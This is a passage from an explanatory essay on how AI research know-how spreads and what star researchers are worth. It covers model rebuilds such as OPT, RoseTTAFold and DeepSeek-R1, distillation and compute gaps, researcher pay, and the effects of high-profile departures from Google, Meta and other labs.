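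Running the team is also a skill, though harder to define. Lambert says that the core group at a successful laboratory stays small as the company grows, and ideally works in one room, because decisions about the network and the data affect one another and only a few people can make them. Collecting data and writing tests are much easier to hand to a large staff. A company can do plenty of good research in separate teams and still fail to combine it into a good model. *Patterns of successful AI research labs*, a short post by an engineer, adds that training code is fairly short but hard for non-specialists to follow. It recommends starting with three to seven people who work well together and adding others slowly.

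Lambert draws on his own projects and on private conversations with leaders at frontier laboratories, which outsiders cannot check. He also judges a company's research culture partly by how quickly it releases good models, so the link he draws between good culture and good models is partly circular.

### From logbook to software

Much of this know-how is now public. *Resources* (2024), a page in the online handbook ML Engineering, recommends logbooks by Meta and BigScience as one of the best sources on handling unstable runs and choosing settings. BigScience is an international collaboration that trained the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM in 2022. The course notes use Meta's wasted trials to teach students to test their code before an expensive run. In August 2026, Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) offered "do-this-not-that" lessons from runs on the American laboratory's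 supercomputers, covering data preparation, checkpoints and automatic restarts. Argonne wrote the guide for people who know supercomputers but may be new to training language models.

Software has also taken over work that the OPT engineers did by hand. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model in 2024, on about 16,000 chips, the run had 419 failures in 54 days, or roughly one every three hours. Software handled about 99 per cent of them, whereas engineers had handled about a third of the restarts for OPT. Other know-how became largely unnecessary. Many later teams switched to bfloat16, a number format that covers a much wider range of values, so they seldom need the scaling factor that Meta's engineers had learned to watch.

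Ai2 goes further than publishing logbooks by making its Olmo models fully open, which means releasing the training data and code along with the parameters. Lambert thinks that two to four focused engineers could now apply the methods of Tülu 3, a project with more than twenty authors, and that advancing the frontier takes about ten times the resources needed to repeat well-documented work. These are an experienced practitioner's estimates, but if they are even roughly right, writing the methods down saves later teams most of the labour.

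But the largest training runs have the least public documentation. Tülu 3 used about ten tests to judge its models, while a frontier laboratory may use hundreds, and Lambert says best practice for using that many is far from established. Someone who reads the OPT logbook can learn to lower the learning rate when the loss jumps, but still has to decide whether a different network on twenty times as many chips has gone wrong for the same reason. The leading companies presumably keep records of such decisions but don't publish them, so outsiders can't tell how much of the remaining knowledge is hard to write down and how much is only secret.

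### Three systems that outsiders rebuilt

OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in a May 2020 paper but did not release the model. The paper gave the size and shape of the network and the proportions of the data mix. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who relied on donated computing time, released open models with 6 billion parameters in 2021 and 20 billion in February 2022. Meta released a full-sized copy in May 2022, two years after the paper, and BLOOM followed that July.

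Susan Zhang, in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, wrote that Meta hoped to bring "more voices to the frontier of large language model creation". Zhang had earlier worked at OpenAI, though on a program that plays the video game Dota 2, so the team had some experience of OpenAI's way of working. It didn't need distillation, because it could train on ordinary text as OpenAI had done. Few organisations had a thousand suitable chips to spare, and fewer still wanted to use them for months on a model to share with other researchers, so the two-year delay doesn't show that GPT-3 was hard to understand.

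AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, is a better test of skill. When it won an international contest by a wide margin in late 2020, DeepMind had explained it only in outline. According to Anson Ho in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), outsiders knew that the program compared the sequences of related proteins, that it used attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, and that its last stage took account of how shapes rotate in space. They did not know its exact design, training objective or training tricks.

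A small academic team nevertheless published a similar program, RoseTTAFold, in July 2021, on the same day DeepMind published its full description of AlphaFold 2. On the contest's proteins, RoseTTAFold scored about 80 per cent on a standard measure of how well predicted and real shapes match, against 90 per cent for AlphaFold 2. Ho estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute. He assumes the team's chips ran at their ordinary 16-bit speed, but they also have a mode for neural networks that is about four times faster. If the team used that mode and kept the chips equally busy, RoseTTAFold used more compute than AlphaFold 2.

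The team worked in David Baker's University of Washington laboratory, which had studied protein structure for decades and had come second in the same contest. Its members had not worked on AlphaFold 2 and had no access to the program, so they couldn't have distilled it. They had DeepMind's outline, the knowledge that the problem could be solved, and extensive experience of their own.

OpenAI revealed even less about o1, its first reasoning model, which it announced in September 2024. It hid most of the model's reasoning from users and said little about the method. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model in November, then released R1 in January 2025 with its parameters and a paper on how it had trained the model. DeepSeek had rewarded the model for correct answers to problems a computer can check, such as mathematics, and the model learned useful ways of reasoning by trial and error. Ho's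 colleagues estimate that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and their much more speculative estimate for o1 is ten times as high. Other laboratories followed within months. Ho has heard that Anthropic needed only about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, though he adds that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

Liang's reported remarks to investors in July 2026 suggest why this was so quick. In 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a selection of those remarks, he says that research on this kind of reasoning takes very few chips and mainly needs ideas, so anyone can try it. On that account, the most valuable thing OpenAI revealed was that such reasoning worked. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners attempted with more confidence once somebody had run it.

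Distillation may have helped DeepSeek too, but the evidence is weak. Users could not see o1's full reasoning, which made it hard to copy directly, though DeepSeek could have trained on other text from OpenAI's models. Analysts have compared the words that different models overuse, and their results could mean that DeepSeek trained first on OpenAI's outputs and later on Google's. Ho is unsure how much weight to give this, because he has heard people suggest that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's data. More recently, Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. As for direct experience, Liang said in an interview translated by ChinaTalk that nobody on the team behind V2, an earlier DeepSeek model, had returned to China from abroad.

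| Original | Announced | Close copy | Delay | What the rebuilders had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 | 24 months | A detailed paper, and a colleague who had done other work at OpenAI |
| AlphaFold 2 | November 2020 | RoseTTAFold, July 2021 | About 7 months | An outline, and long experience of the same problem |
| o1 | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months | Proof that it could be done, and possibly text from rival models |

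The teams with the most detailed description of the original model took the longest to rebuild it. Three cases can't establish a trend, and these three differ in many other ways, but chips and motivation seem to have affected the timing more than documents did. The field also had many more experienced people in 2024 than in 2020. The table includes only successes, because laboratories have little reason to announce a failed attempt to copy a rival.

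### Catching up with a tenth of the compute

Rebuilding one system is easier than keeping up year after year with a richer competitor. Ho's essay is about laboratories with about a tenth of the compute available at the frontier. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Laboratories with less compute can invent better methods, copy existing ones or distil other laboratories' models. Ho mainly argues that a method narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer laboratory more than the richer one, because a method that makes both twice as efficient still leaves the richer one ten times ahead.

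A laboratory short of chips has good reason to try risky inventions that could save compute, while a company risking an enormous training run may prefer a recipe it trusts. Ho says DeepSeek's researchers showed great taste in inventions such as their attention design. But inventors need compute to test their ideas, and some ideas, like the transformer, are more useful to companies with more chips. Richer companies can also pay researchers more. Ho points out that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, although he admits their inventors may not have needed much compute to come up with them.

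Copying depends on spillovers, the benefits that one group's research gives to others who did not pay for it. They reach poorer laboratories through publications, gossip and hiring, but richer companies also read the poorer ones' papers. Ho cites a finding from economics that when other firms in related technologies raise their research spending by 10 per cent, a firm's own market value rises by 2 to 3 per cent. That figure isn't directly comparable with compute, but the effect seems to him too small to offset a tenfold disadvantage. Copying also takes time, since a laboratory that understood a rival's model perfectly on the day of release might still need three months to train its own. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently still have to find out for themselves what works.

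Ho thinks distillation is the most promising of the three. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from R1, or some 4 billion tokens, to train smaller models from other companies, including several from Alibaba's Qwen family. The results depend heavily on the size of the model and on the test:

| Model | Active parameters | MATH (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
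| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen trained on R1's outputs | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Same | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Same | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's mathematical ability, but its science score was not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four answers. A single test can therefore make distillation look far more powerful than it is. Ho has only rough evidence about broader ability. Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of its training method. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they come from, and people comparing answers preferred the full GPT-5 to its mini version only about 56 per cent of the time. From this, Ho guesses that distillation can reduce the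 compute needed several times over, but less than tenfold.

A frontier company can also keep its strongest model to itself or offer it only to chosen customers. Ho accepts Lambert's argument that a good reasoning model needs a lot of its own trial and error, which a laboratory cannot get from a rival's answers. He concludes that laboratories with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete fully at the frontier, though he calls his evidence limited and does not rule out a breakthrough.

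Ho's argument depends heavily on the assumption that the first two methods, invention and copying, favour neither side, because savings multiply. If distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of four, invention and copying together need to cut it only by another factor of two and a half to reach a tenfold saving. Ho gives sensible reasons for thinking they don't, but he has no measurements of either.

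### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, offer a rough check on this, since many come from laboratories with less compute. Epoch AI compares them with the frontier using an index that combines many benchmarks, and Ho describes the lag as roughly constant, even though the gap in training compute has grown. The lag also depends on which laboratories choose to publish their models, so it would grow if a strong one stopped, even if no one had become less skilled. Meta, which argued strongly for open models in 2024, has since moved towards closed ones, and Alibaba keeps its best models closed. Baidu moved towards open models after R1 appeared.

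Liang has given his own estimate of how far DeepSeek, which releases its models openly, is behind the leading American companies. According to Zhang Yushuo's report for Yicai on the 2026 investor meeting, *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, DeepSeek believes it is 12 to 18 months behind while using about a twentieth of their computing power. It hopes to cut the lag to between three and six months. The estimate looks less exact in a transcript by Tencent's technology news service, carried in 华尔街见闻's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*. There, Liang says 12 months, then 12 to 18, then 6 to 12, and finally sums it up as two years.

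Whether using a twentieth of the compute shows exceptional skill depends on how fast everybody's methods are improving. If the compute needed for a given result falls tenfold each year, the central guess in the Epoch AI review of algorithmic progress, a laboratory that only kept up with the field could match a 16-month-old model with a twentieth of the compute. If the compute needed only halves each year, which is at the low end of the review's range, the same saving would take more than four years, and DeepSeek's people would deserve a lot of credit.

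### What Liang said in 2024 and 2026

In 2024, when Liang named his team's know-how as DeepSeek's lasting advantage, he also said that bans on shipments of advanced chips were the problem, and that money never had been. By July 2026, according to Yicai, he attributed every difference he saw between China and the United States, in talent, models and applications, to computing power. He said the largest models now used about 800 billion parameters at a time, while China's most advanced used tens of billions. DeepSeek could not have afforded to train one of the largest models even with all the money it had just raised.

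Liang does not appear to have changed his mind about people. In the Tencent transcript, he calls keeping the team stable DeepSeek's greatest core interest and perhaps its only one. He says other shortages might delay the company by half a year or a year, but it is certain to succeed if the team stays together.

In the same meeting he said that the shortage of AI talent was easing and that companies could train people quickly. The two remarks are consistent if he values the group more than any of its members. He told investors that DeepSeek's advantage came from how it organised and motivated its people, not from having cleverer ones, which is close to the organisational view. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* notes that he kept describing his staff as "regular people" and that he avoids glorifying individual researchers. He may well believe this, but a founder who fears losing staff also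 has good reason not to tell rivals which employees matter most.

Liang also made a stronger claim about know-how than he had in 2024. In remarks published by 凤凰网科技, he said that even if a company releases its model and tells others everything, they still face a very high barrier. He worried that competitors running DeepSeek's models would get some details wrong and end up with worse results or higher costs, and he estimated that running them would cost Alibaba or Tencent several times as much as it cost DeepSeek. He was speaking to investors and had an obvious interest in saying this. His claim goes against the expectation that a finished model, being a perfect copy, should need little know-how to use. Others can certainly make the model work, but serving it cheaply to millions of people seems to take know-how of its own.

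Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, report that DeepSeek told prospective investors it was suspending its second funding round days after the remarks spread online. ChinaTalk says Liang was reportedly furious about the leak. These reactions make the unconfirmed remarks somewhat more credible, though a company might also react badly to an inaccurate transcript.

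### Did the know-how travel?

Laboratories may rebuild models quickly because know-how spreads easily, or because many of them already have people who can work things out for themselves. AlphaFold 2 and o1 point mostly to the second explanation, because the rebuilders succeeded before anyone had published full instructions. Some know-how surely reached o1's imitators by word of mouth, and Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI. But if the rumour of two weeks is true, that left little time for teaching, though enough for experts to start an experiment they had half expected to try.

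Western physicists matched the Russian sapphire measurements only after exchanges of visits, but there is no sign that DeepSeek or the Baker laboratory needed anything similar. They already had shared tools, code and benchmarks but lacked a reason to commit months of effort to one approach out of many. A rival's success gave them that reason, much as Hiroshima did for Stalin's physicists.

Rapid rebuilding weakens one part of the people-driven view. If several laboratories can rebuild a major advance within months, the advance did not depend for long on know-how that only its inventors had. But the inventors chose the right approach when nobody knew it would work, and we can learn little from the rebuilding about how many people could have done that. The rebuilders were also all experts with good access to hardware, so their success does not show that skill is common.

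A better test would be a group that has plenty of chips and the published guides but no experience of large training runs. The readers of Argonne's guide are fairly close to this. If they can train good models without hiring anyone from a frontier laboratory, then the standard craft has been codified, and any advantage a laboratory still has in its people must come from the new work they do.

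## The market for researchers as evidence, 2023 to 2026

AI companies act as if a few people's new work is very valuable. They have reportedly offered some researchers $100 million or more. The managers making these offers are well informed, but they are also competing with rivals and spending shareholders' money, so the offers are harder to interpret than they seem.

### Buying teams and bidding for individuals

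In 2024, Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired researchers from the start-ups Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, respectively, without buying the start-ups. Typically, the large company paid to license the start-up's technology and hired its leaders, who brought colleagues with them. The Character.AI deal cost Google about $2.7 billion, according to The Indian Express (2026).

Google mainly wanted Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer. He had left Google in 2021 to found Character.AI with Daniel De Freitas, and both men returned in August 2024 (Quartz, 2026). Shazeer stayed for 22 months, so the payment works out to about $120 million per month, although it also covered the licence and the rest of the team.

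Meta tried to recruit individual researchers in 2025. It reportedly offered $250 million over four years to one researcher, who had helped found a start-up that trained AI programs to use computers. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders give this figure in *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, an essay on Schneier on Security. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, mention reports of pay packages worth hundreds of millions and even billions of dollars. Companies rarely confirm such numbers, and the largest packages usually include shares that the employee receives only by staying.

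On 18 June 2026, Shazeer announced that he was leaving Google for OpenAI. A few days later John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, said he was going to Anthropic. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by as much as 7.2 per cent on the following Monday, according to *Alphabet Stock Tumbles 7% As Second AI Star Exits*, a syndicated report in NDTV Profit.

That fall should not be treated as the market's price for two researchers. Amazon fell by as much as 5 per cent on the same day, and Microsoft and Meta by more than 3 per cent. One analyst told the agency that investors were selling companies that spend heavily on AI computing and buying the companies that supply them. Morningstar's *Alphabet* did not change its estimate of the shares' value. Fears about Alphabet's spending plans also affected its shares, cutting its market value by half a trillion dollars in one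 day a few months later, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*.

### What 42,000 careers show

Record offers go to very few people. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger group, using AI papers linked to American employment records to follow 42,000 researchers between 2001 and 2021. The share working in industry rose from 48 per cent in 2001 to 68 per cent in 2019.

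| Annual pay of the top 1 per cent (2015 dollars) | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | $595,000 | $1,940,000 |
| Universities | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Gap | $294,000 | about $1,500,000 |

The gap between the best-paid people in industry and in universities therefore grew about fivefold, compared with only 75 per cent among scientists in general. The industry figures are probably too low, because they leave out unexercised share options and any gains on shares people own.

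Top pay in industry rose sharply in the early 2010s, around the time Hinton's group won the ImageNet contest. The timing fits the people-driven view and the compute view equally well, since few people then knew how to train a neural network, and the chips that made their skill profitable arrived in the same years.

The study also found that after 2017 young researchers moved more often to companies at least twenty years old with at least 1,000 employees. The yearly rate rose from 2.6 to 3.8 per cent, while moves to all other firms stayed flat. Akcigit and colleagues connect this to the transformer, which suited companies with plenty of data and computing power. Part of the rise may be due to Google reaching the twenty-year threshold in 2018, when moves there would have begun to count.

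To find out how moving to industry changes a researcher's output, the economists compared people who left universities for industry with people of the same age and field who moved between universities. Comparing only people who changed jobs was sensible, because those willing to move probably differ from those who stay. Three years after the move, those who had gone to industry were publishing about 65 per cent fewer papers a year than the comparison group, obtaining 530 per cent more patents and earning 63 per cent more.

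Fewer papers mean that less of what these researchers know becomes codified knowledge, which supports the claim that publications do not pass on everything a laboratory knows. The decline does not measure how much they are withholding, because some may have moved from research to building products, and patents make inventions public even while restricting who can use them. Some of the extra pay may also compensate researchers for not being allowed to publish. Schneier and Sanders cite evidence that companies can fill research jobs that allow publishing at salaries about 20 per cent lower than those for similar jobs that forbid it.

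All these data predate ChatGPT and the bidding of 2025, so they can't explain offers in the hundreds of millions. To explain those offers, it helps to have a theory of why the top earners in some occupations make so much more than the rest.

### How a small advantage earns a large salary

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), by Anson Ho, puts the pay of an AI postdoctoral researcher at about $50,000 a year and that of the most sought-after people at over $30 million. These rough estimates differ by a factor of 600. Ho thinks pay could differ enormously even if the stars were only slightly better at research, so the gap doesn't show that they are hundreds of times better.

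He relies on the economist Sherwin Rosen's idea of the superstar effect. It requires that one person's work reach a very large market, and that a larger quantity of lesser work be a poor substitute for the best. Sprinting meets both conditions, because a billion people can watch the same race and two slower runners can't combine their efforts to beat Usain Bolt. Bolt won the 100 metres at the London Olympics by 0.12 seconds, but hardly anyone remembers who came second.

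AI research meets the first condition because nearly a billion people use ChatGPT, which runs on a handful of models. An improvement to one of them reaches every user at once. The second condition is harder to establish, and Ho illustrates it with a laboratory that can run only ten large experiments at a time. A star researcher learns something useful from three of them, while a very good one learns from two. He argues that hiring more very good researchers helps little because they end up with the same two insights.

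Ho does not put a price on the insights, but made-up numbers can illustrate the effect. Suppose that each insight is worth $30 million to the laboratory, and that very good researchers are easy enough to find that they earn $300,000. Employing the star instead of one of them brings in one more insight. If several laboratories want her, they will bid her salary up to nearly $30.3 million. She then earns about a hundred times as much as a very good researcher, although she is one and a half times as good.

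Her colleague's salary is far below the $60 million that his two insights are worth, because the laboratory could easily replace him. Pay in this example depends on what a company would lose by hiring the next candidate instead, so it is a poor measure of anyone's total contribution.

The example depends on very good researchers all missing the same things. Suppose instead that each has an independent one-in-five chance of learning from any given experiment. The chance that two of them both learn nothing from it is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, so together they would learn from an average of 3.6 experiments out of ten. That is more than the star does, and the two would cost only $600,000. Whether a laboratory should pay for a star therefore depends partly on how alike its other researchers are, which nobody seems to have measured.

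Skill gaps might also be large. Ho notes in a footnote that research draws on several abilities, such as inventing algorithms and managing many chips, and that these may multiply. If they do, someone who is 50 per cent better than a colleague at each of five abilities would be 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, times as productive. Gaps that large would also produce a few very high salaries, so salary data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

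A shortage of compute strengthens the superstar effect. If experiments were free, a lab could run a hundred and would have less need for someone with the taste to choose ten. Labs therefore pay so much for research taste partly because chips are expensive.

### What else the money may buy

Even the highest salaries are small compared with the cost of computing. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on AI in 2025, according to Schneier and Sanders. A hundred contracts like Meta's $250 million offer would cost about $6 billion a year, less than 2 per cent of that. In 2026, Google abandoned a model called Gemini 3.5 Pro. An analyst quoted in Bloomberg's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model* estimates that training runs for such a model can cost up to $400 million. Someone who could have prevented one such failure might have been worth Meta's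 offer.

Some of the money probably pays for secrets, such as the results of expensive experiments that rivals haven't run. A researcher who knows them is valuable to a new employer even if she is not especially gifted, although the secrets lose value quickly as methods change. If the highest offers went to people who had recently left a leading laboratory, that would not show whether companies were paying mainly for secrets or for skill, because those people probably know the most valuable secrets and are probably also the most skilled.

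Many star researchers also manage teams. Ho gives the example of Noam Brown, a well-known researcher who describes himself as a manager at OpenAI. If Brown helps thirty people work better, some of his value comes through their work rather than his own research. This is closer to the organisational view, although the organisation would still depend on one person's skill as a manager.

Competition can raise pay even further above what someone adds to the field. Suppose a company thinks reaching some future form of AI first would be worth $1 trillion. It would pay up to $100 million for a researcher who improved its chances by a hundredth of a percentage point. But if she only helps it get there a week before a rival, the world gains almost nothing. Ho compares this with traders who spend huge sums to make a trade slightly faster. Companies may also hire people to weaken a competitor. A former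 OpenAI researcher suggested to Kahn and Goldman that OpenAI had hired staff from one start-up partly to make it harder for that start-up to raise money.

Employers could also be overestimating their star researchers. Ho raises this possibility too, and he knows of no good way to measure a researcher's quality. The available tests use small, isolated tasks, whereas real projects involve millions of lines of code and a lot of coordination. A company that overpays for a researcher may therefore never find out, because it can't see what its models would have been like without her.

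High pay is decent evidence that companies think a few people are hard to replace. It is much weaker evidence of how much better those people are, and weaker still of whether AI as a whole would progress more slowly without them. What happened when they changed employers is better evidence on that last question.

### Meta, Thinking Machines and xAI

Meta put its expensive recruits in a new group under Alexandr Wang. The group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 and had a stronger one, Muse Wonder, by October. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines the results of nine tests into an index. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Muse Wonder scored 50 on this index, compared with 59 for the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and 49 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

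Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Meta's Muse Wonder beat the overall leader by 1,659 points to 1,609 on one of the tests, which covers multi-step office work. Meta was therefore close to the frontier about a year after its hiring spree.

It is impossible to say how much of this the recruits achieved, because Meta was also spending heavily on chips and the new group changed who made the decisions. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that several recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. A company could also do well without taking part in the bidding. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, scored 1,678 on the office-work test, slightly more than Muse Wonder. Kahn and Goldman point out that Chinese laboratories have built competitive models without drawing on the same pool of people. But China may have excellent researchers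 of its own, so this comparison is stronger evidence against the need for enormous salaries than against the importance of skill.

Thinking Machines Lab had the opposite problem to Meta's, with famous people but limited resources. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded it with several colleagues. In July 2025 it raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, before it had a product. Co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta later that year. In January 2026, co-founders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz, another early team member. By then, the company had released only some research and a tool for fine-tuning other people's models. In July 2026, Lilian Weng announced that she was leaving, the fourth co-founder to do so within a year.

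These departures are weak evidence that stars can't do much without an established company behind them. Thinking Machines was less than a year old when most of the researchers left, and Kahn and Goldman offer several reasons for their leaving. Larger companies could pay more in cash and in shares that were easier to sell. New laboratories may also have trouble getting enough chips, and some staff had been frustrated by unclear product plans. People left at least partly because of the company's difficulties, so it is hard to treat those difficulties as a result of their leaving. Weng said that being a co-founder was affecting her health and that she wanted a narrower role, reasons unrelated to the quality of the research.

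Several of the people who founded xAI with Elon Musk in 2023 have also left. In October 2026 xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 1,638 on the same office-work test, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon and just behind Muse Wonder. So the company remained competitive without them, at least on that kind of task. Perhaps it had already absorbed what they knew, or had enough chips to make up for losing them. It might also have done better if they had stayed.

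### Google after its Gemini leaders left

Google is the most interesting of these cases because it lost so many senior people so quickly. On 5 August 2026, less than seven weeks after Shazeer's announcement, Jeff Dean, Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat, four more of its best-known researchers and engineers, left to start a company called Discovery Loop. Demis Hassabis also handed the daily running of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu. Cai reported for Reuters, in *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*, that Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer, all of whom had now left, had jointly led the development of Gemini.

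Alphabet's shares fell 4 per cent on the news. That August, according to Xataka, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote off Gemini and dropped DeepMind from its list of frontier laboratories. The table shows what happened to the models before and after the departures.

| Date | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer lead Gemini | Gemini 3 catches up with the leading models |
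| June 2026 | Shazeer and Jumper leave | Gemini 3.5 Pro misses its launch date, and Google later abandons it |
| August 2026 | Dean, Vinyals, Le and Ghemawat leave | Gemini 4 remains unreleased |
| 30 September 2026 | | Gemini 4 Argon ties with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the index, at 53 |
| 28 October 2026 | | Gemini 4 Carbon takes first place, at 59 |
| 18 November 2026 | | Gemini 4 Neon comes third, at 61 |

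Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) placed Google back among the top three laboratories. Its *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reported that Neon was Google's fourth new model in seven weeks and that only the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher. Neon also did about as well as Anthropic's best models on an index of programming tasks, although Google had lost Jumper, a key member of its AI coding team. Google did not collapse after its star researchers left, at least in the first few months.

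Argon's 53 and Carbon's 59 should be compared with care because they come from different versions of the Artificial Analysis index. According to Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, Artificial Analysis changed the index a day before it announced Carbon's result, giving more weight to secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks. Before the launch, some Google employees told Bloomberg that Gemini 4 did worse in their own work than on benchmarks, particularly at some kinds of coding. Google denied this, and other employees disagreed.

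A more serious problem is that it takes months to build a model. According to Xataka, Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times in late November that much of the improvement came from investments and bets DeepMind had made six or seven months earlier. That would be April or May, when Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals still led Gemini. The people who left may well have done much of the work behind the recovery. If their absence hurts Google, the damage should show up in the models after Gemini 4.

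Google's problems also started too early for the departures to have caused them. It had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, and the model would already have been in serious trouble when Shazeer announced his move. 肖 (2026), in *谷歌AI人事动荡*, argues that bad organisation both delayed the models and made researchers unhappy, which led to the departures. In this account, Google wants to lead in everything from chips to finished products, so DeepMind has had to compete with other divisions, above all Google's cloud business, for products and resources.

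If that is right, the shake-up could have helped. Cai reports that senior managers in the cloud business welcomed Kavukcuoglu, who had worked with them more closely than Hassabis had. Better coordination might have made up for a real loss of skill, and the test scores would show only the combined result. Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* that Kavukcuoglu gave much of the credit to AI systems that help build their successors, and also pointed to Google's chips and computing infrastructure. Alphabet expected to spend about $205 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure.

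So much was changing at once that even a substantial loss could go unnoticed. Argon scored 23 points more than Google's previous large model, released about seven months earlier. If the departures lowered Argon's score by five points, enough to drop a laboratory several places in the rankings, Argon would have scored 58 without them. Nobody outside the company could tell, because they cannot observe how Google would have done if it had kept its staff.

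Unlike the studies of scientists who died or lost their posts, the AI cases have no comparison group, and the researchers chose when to leave and where to go. OpenAI and Anthropic, which hired Shazeer and Jumper, held the top two places on the index in November, but they were already ahead of Google before those hires.

The cases rule out some extreme claims. A large laboratory doesn't collapse within months of losing its best-known people, and a start-up doesn't reach the frontier within a year just by employing such people. Between those limits, almost any view of how much a star contributes is still possible.

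### Stars or institutions

Schneier and Sanders think companies that bid for star researchers are wasting their money if their aim is to speed up science. They argue that strong institutions matter more, because a strong institution helps all its members work well and outlasts any one of them. They cite a study of papers published between 1900 and 2011, which found that larger teams produced more influential work even after accounting for self-citation. The most highly cited scientists also tend to have many co-authors on their best papers. Their examples of effective institutions include the collaboration that first detected gravitational waves, and Google DeepMind for its work on AlphaFold.

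The evidence on teams is less damaging to the people-driven view than it first appears. A large team can still depend on one member, as a film with a crew of five hundred can depend on its director. Ambitious projects may also attract more and better people, in which case team size is not what makes their papers influential. DeepMind is also a weak example of teams mattering more than individuals, because Jumper was a leader of its AlphaFold team and Anthropic evidently thought he was worth hiring on his own.

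Schneier and Sanders also care about more than speed. They want universities to spread pay evenly, work in the public interest and share control over research. They admire Apertus, a fully open language model built by Swiss public institutions, but say it isn't meant to compete at the frontier. It therefore can't show whether a well-run institution could reach the frontier without star researchers.

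Companies' behaviour suggests that research skill lies somewhere between the individual and the company. The deals of 2024 were for groups of researchers. When Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz returned to OpenAI, the company arranged for Metz and Schoenholz to report to Zoph, and the four people who left Google in August also went together. There would be little reason to hire colleagues if the skill were entirely in one person's head, and hiring a small group would bring little of it along if it were entirely in the company's tools and habits. A few people who are used to working together may be the smallest unit that can carry a laboratory's know-how, which would fit Liang's insistence on keeping DeepSeek's team intact.

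Axios makes a related point about how constant movement between companies can harm research. Research depends on trust and on knowledge that a team builds up over time, so frequent departures can interrupt projects and unsettle the people who remain. If companies keep hiring from the same small circle, they may all pay more for less experienced teams, and the competition for talent could slow their research.

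### What scarce staff can demand

People who are hard to replace can ask for more than money. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist who invests in AI argues that technical staff have unusual power over what their employers build. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, employees threatened to leave together, and he soon returned. Staff at AI companies have also opposed military contracts and pressed for better whistleblower protection.

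The essay, from early 2025, explains this power by supply and demand. It cites an experienced technologist's earlier remark that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, and adds that the number has since grown. Like Bengio's estimate of fifty deep-learning experts, this is one insider's guess. The OpenAI revolt doesn't require such extreme scarcity, because hardly any company could carry on if most of its staff resigned at once, even if each of them were easy to replace.

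One person acting alone has much less influence. The Brookings piece concedes that perhaps no single employee could stop the release of a model she thought too dangerous. Executives control the enormous training budgets, and some people have resigned because they could not change their company's direction, then been replaced by others with similar ideas. The piece calls for employees to organise, for example by asking for a board representative. An investor who talks to many of these people may also hear more from the influential ones than from those whom managers ignore.

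Researchers seem unsure how long their advantage will last. Some told Axios that AI systems might eventually do enough of their work to weaken their bargaining position, which gives them a reason to seek high pay now. They also said they cared about having a say in what their company builds and having access to computing power.

That last demand limits their independence, because only a few organisations can meet it. Dean and his three colleagues were about as well placed as any researchers to leave a large company and set their own direction, but their new company still took investment from Google and arranged to get computing capacity from Google's cloud business.

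## Policy on where researchers study and work, 2019 to 2026

Governments can rarely match the pay that AI companies offer, but they decide who may enter a country to study or work, and sometimes who may leave. How they should use that power depends on which part of the people-driven view is right.

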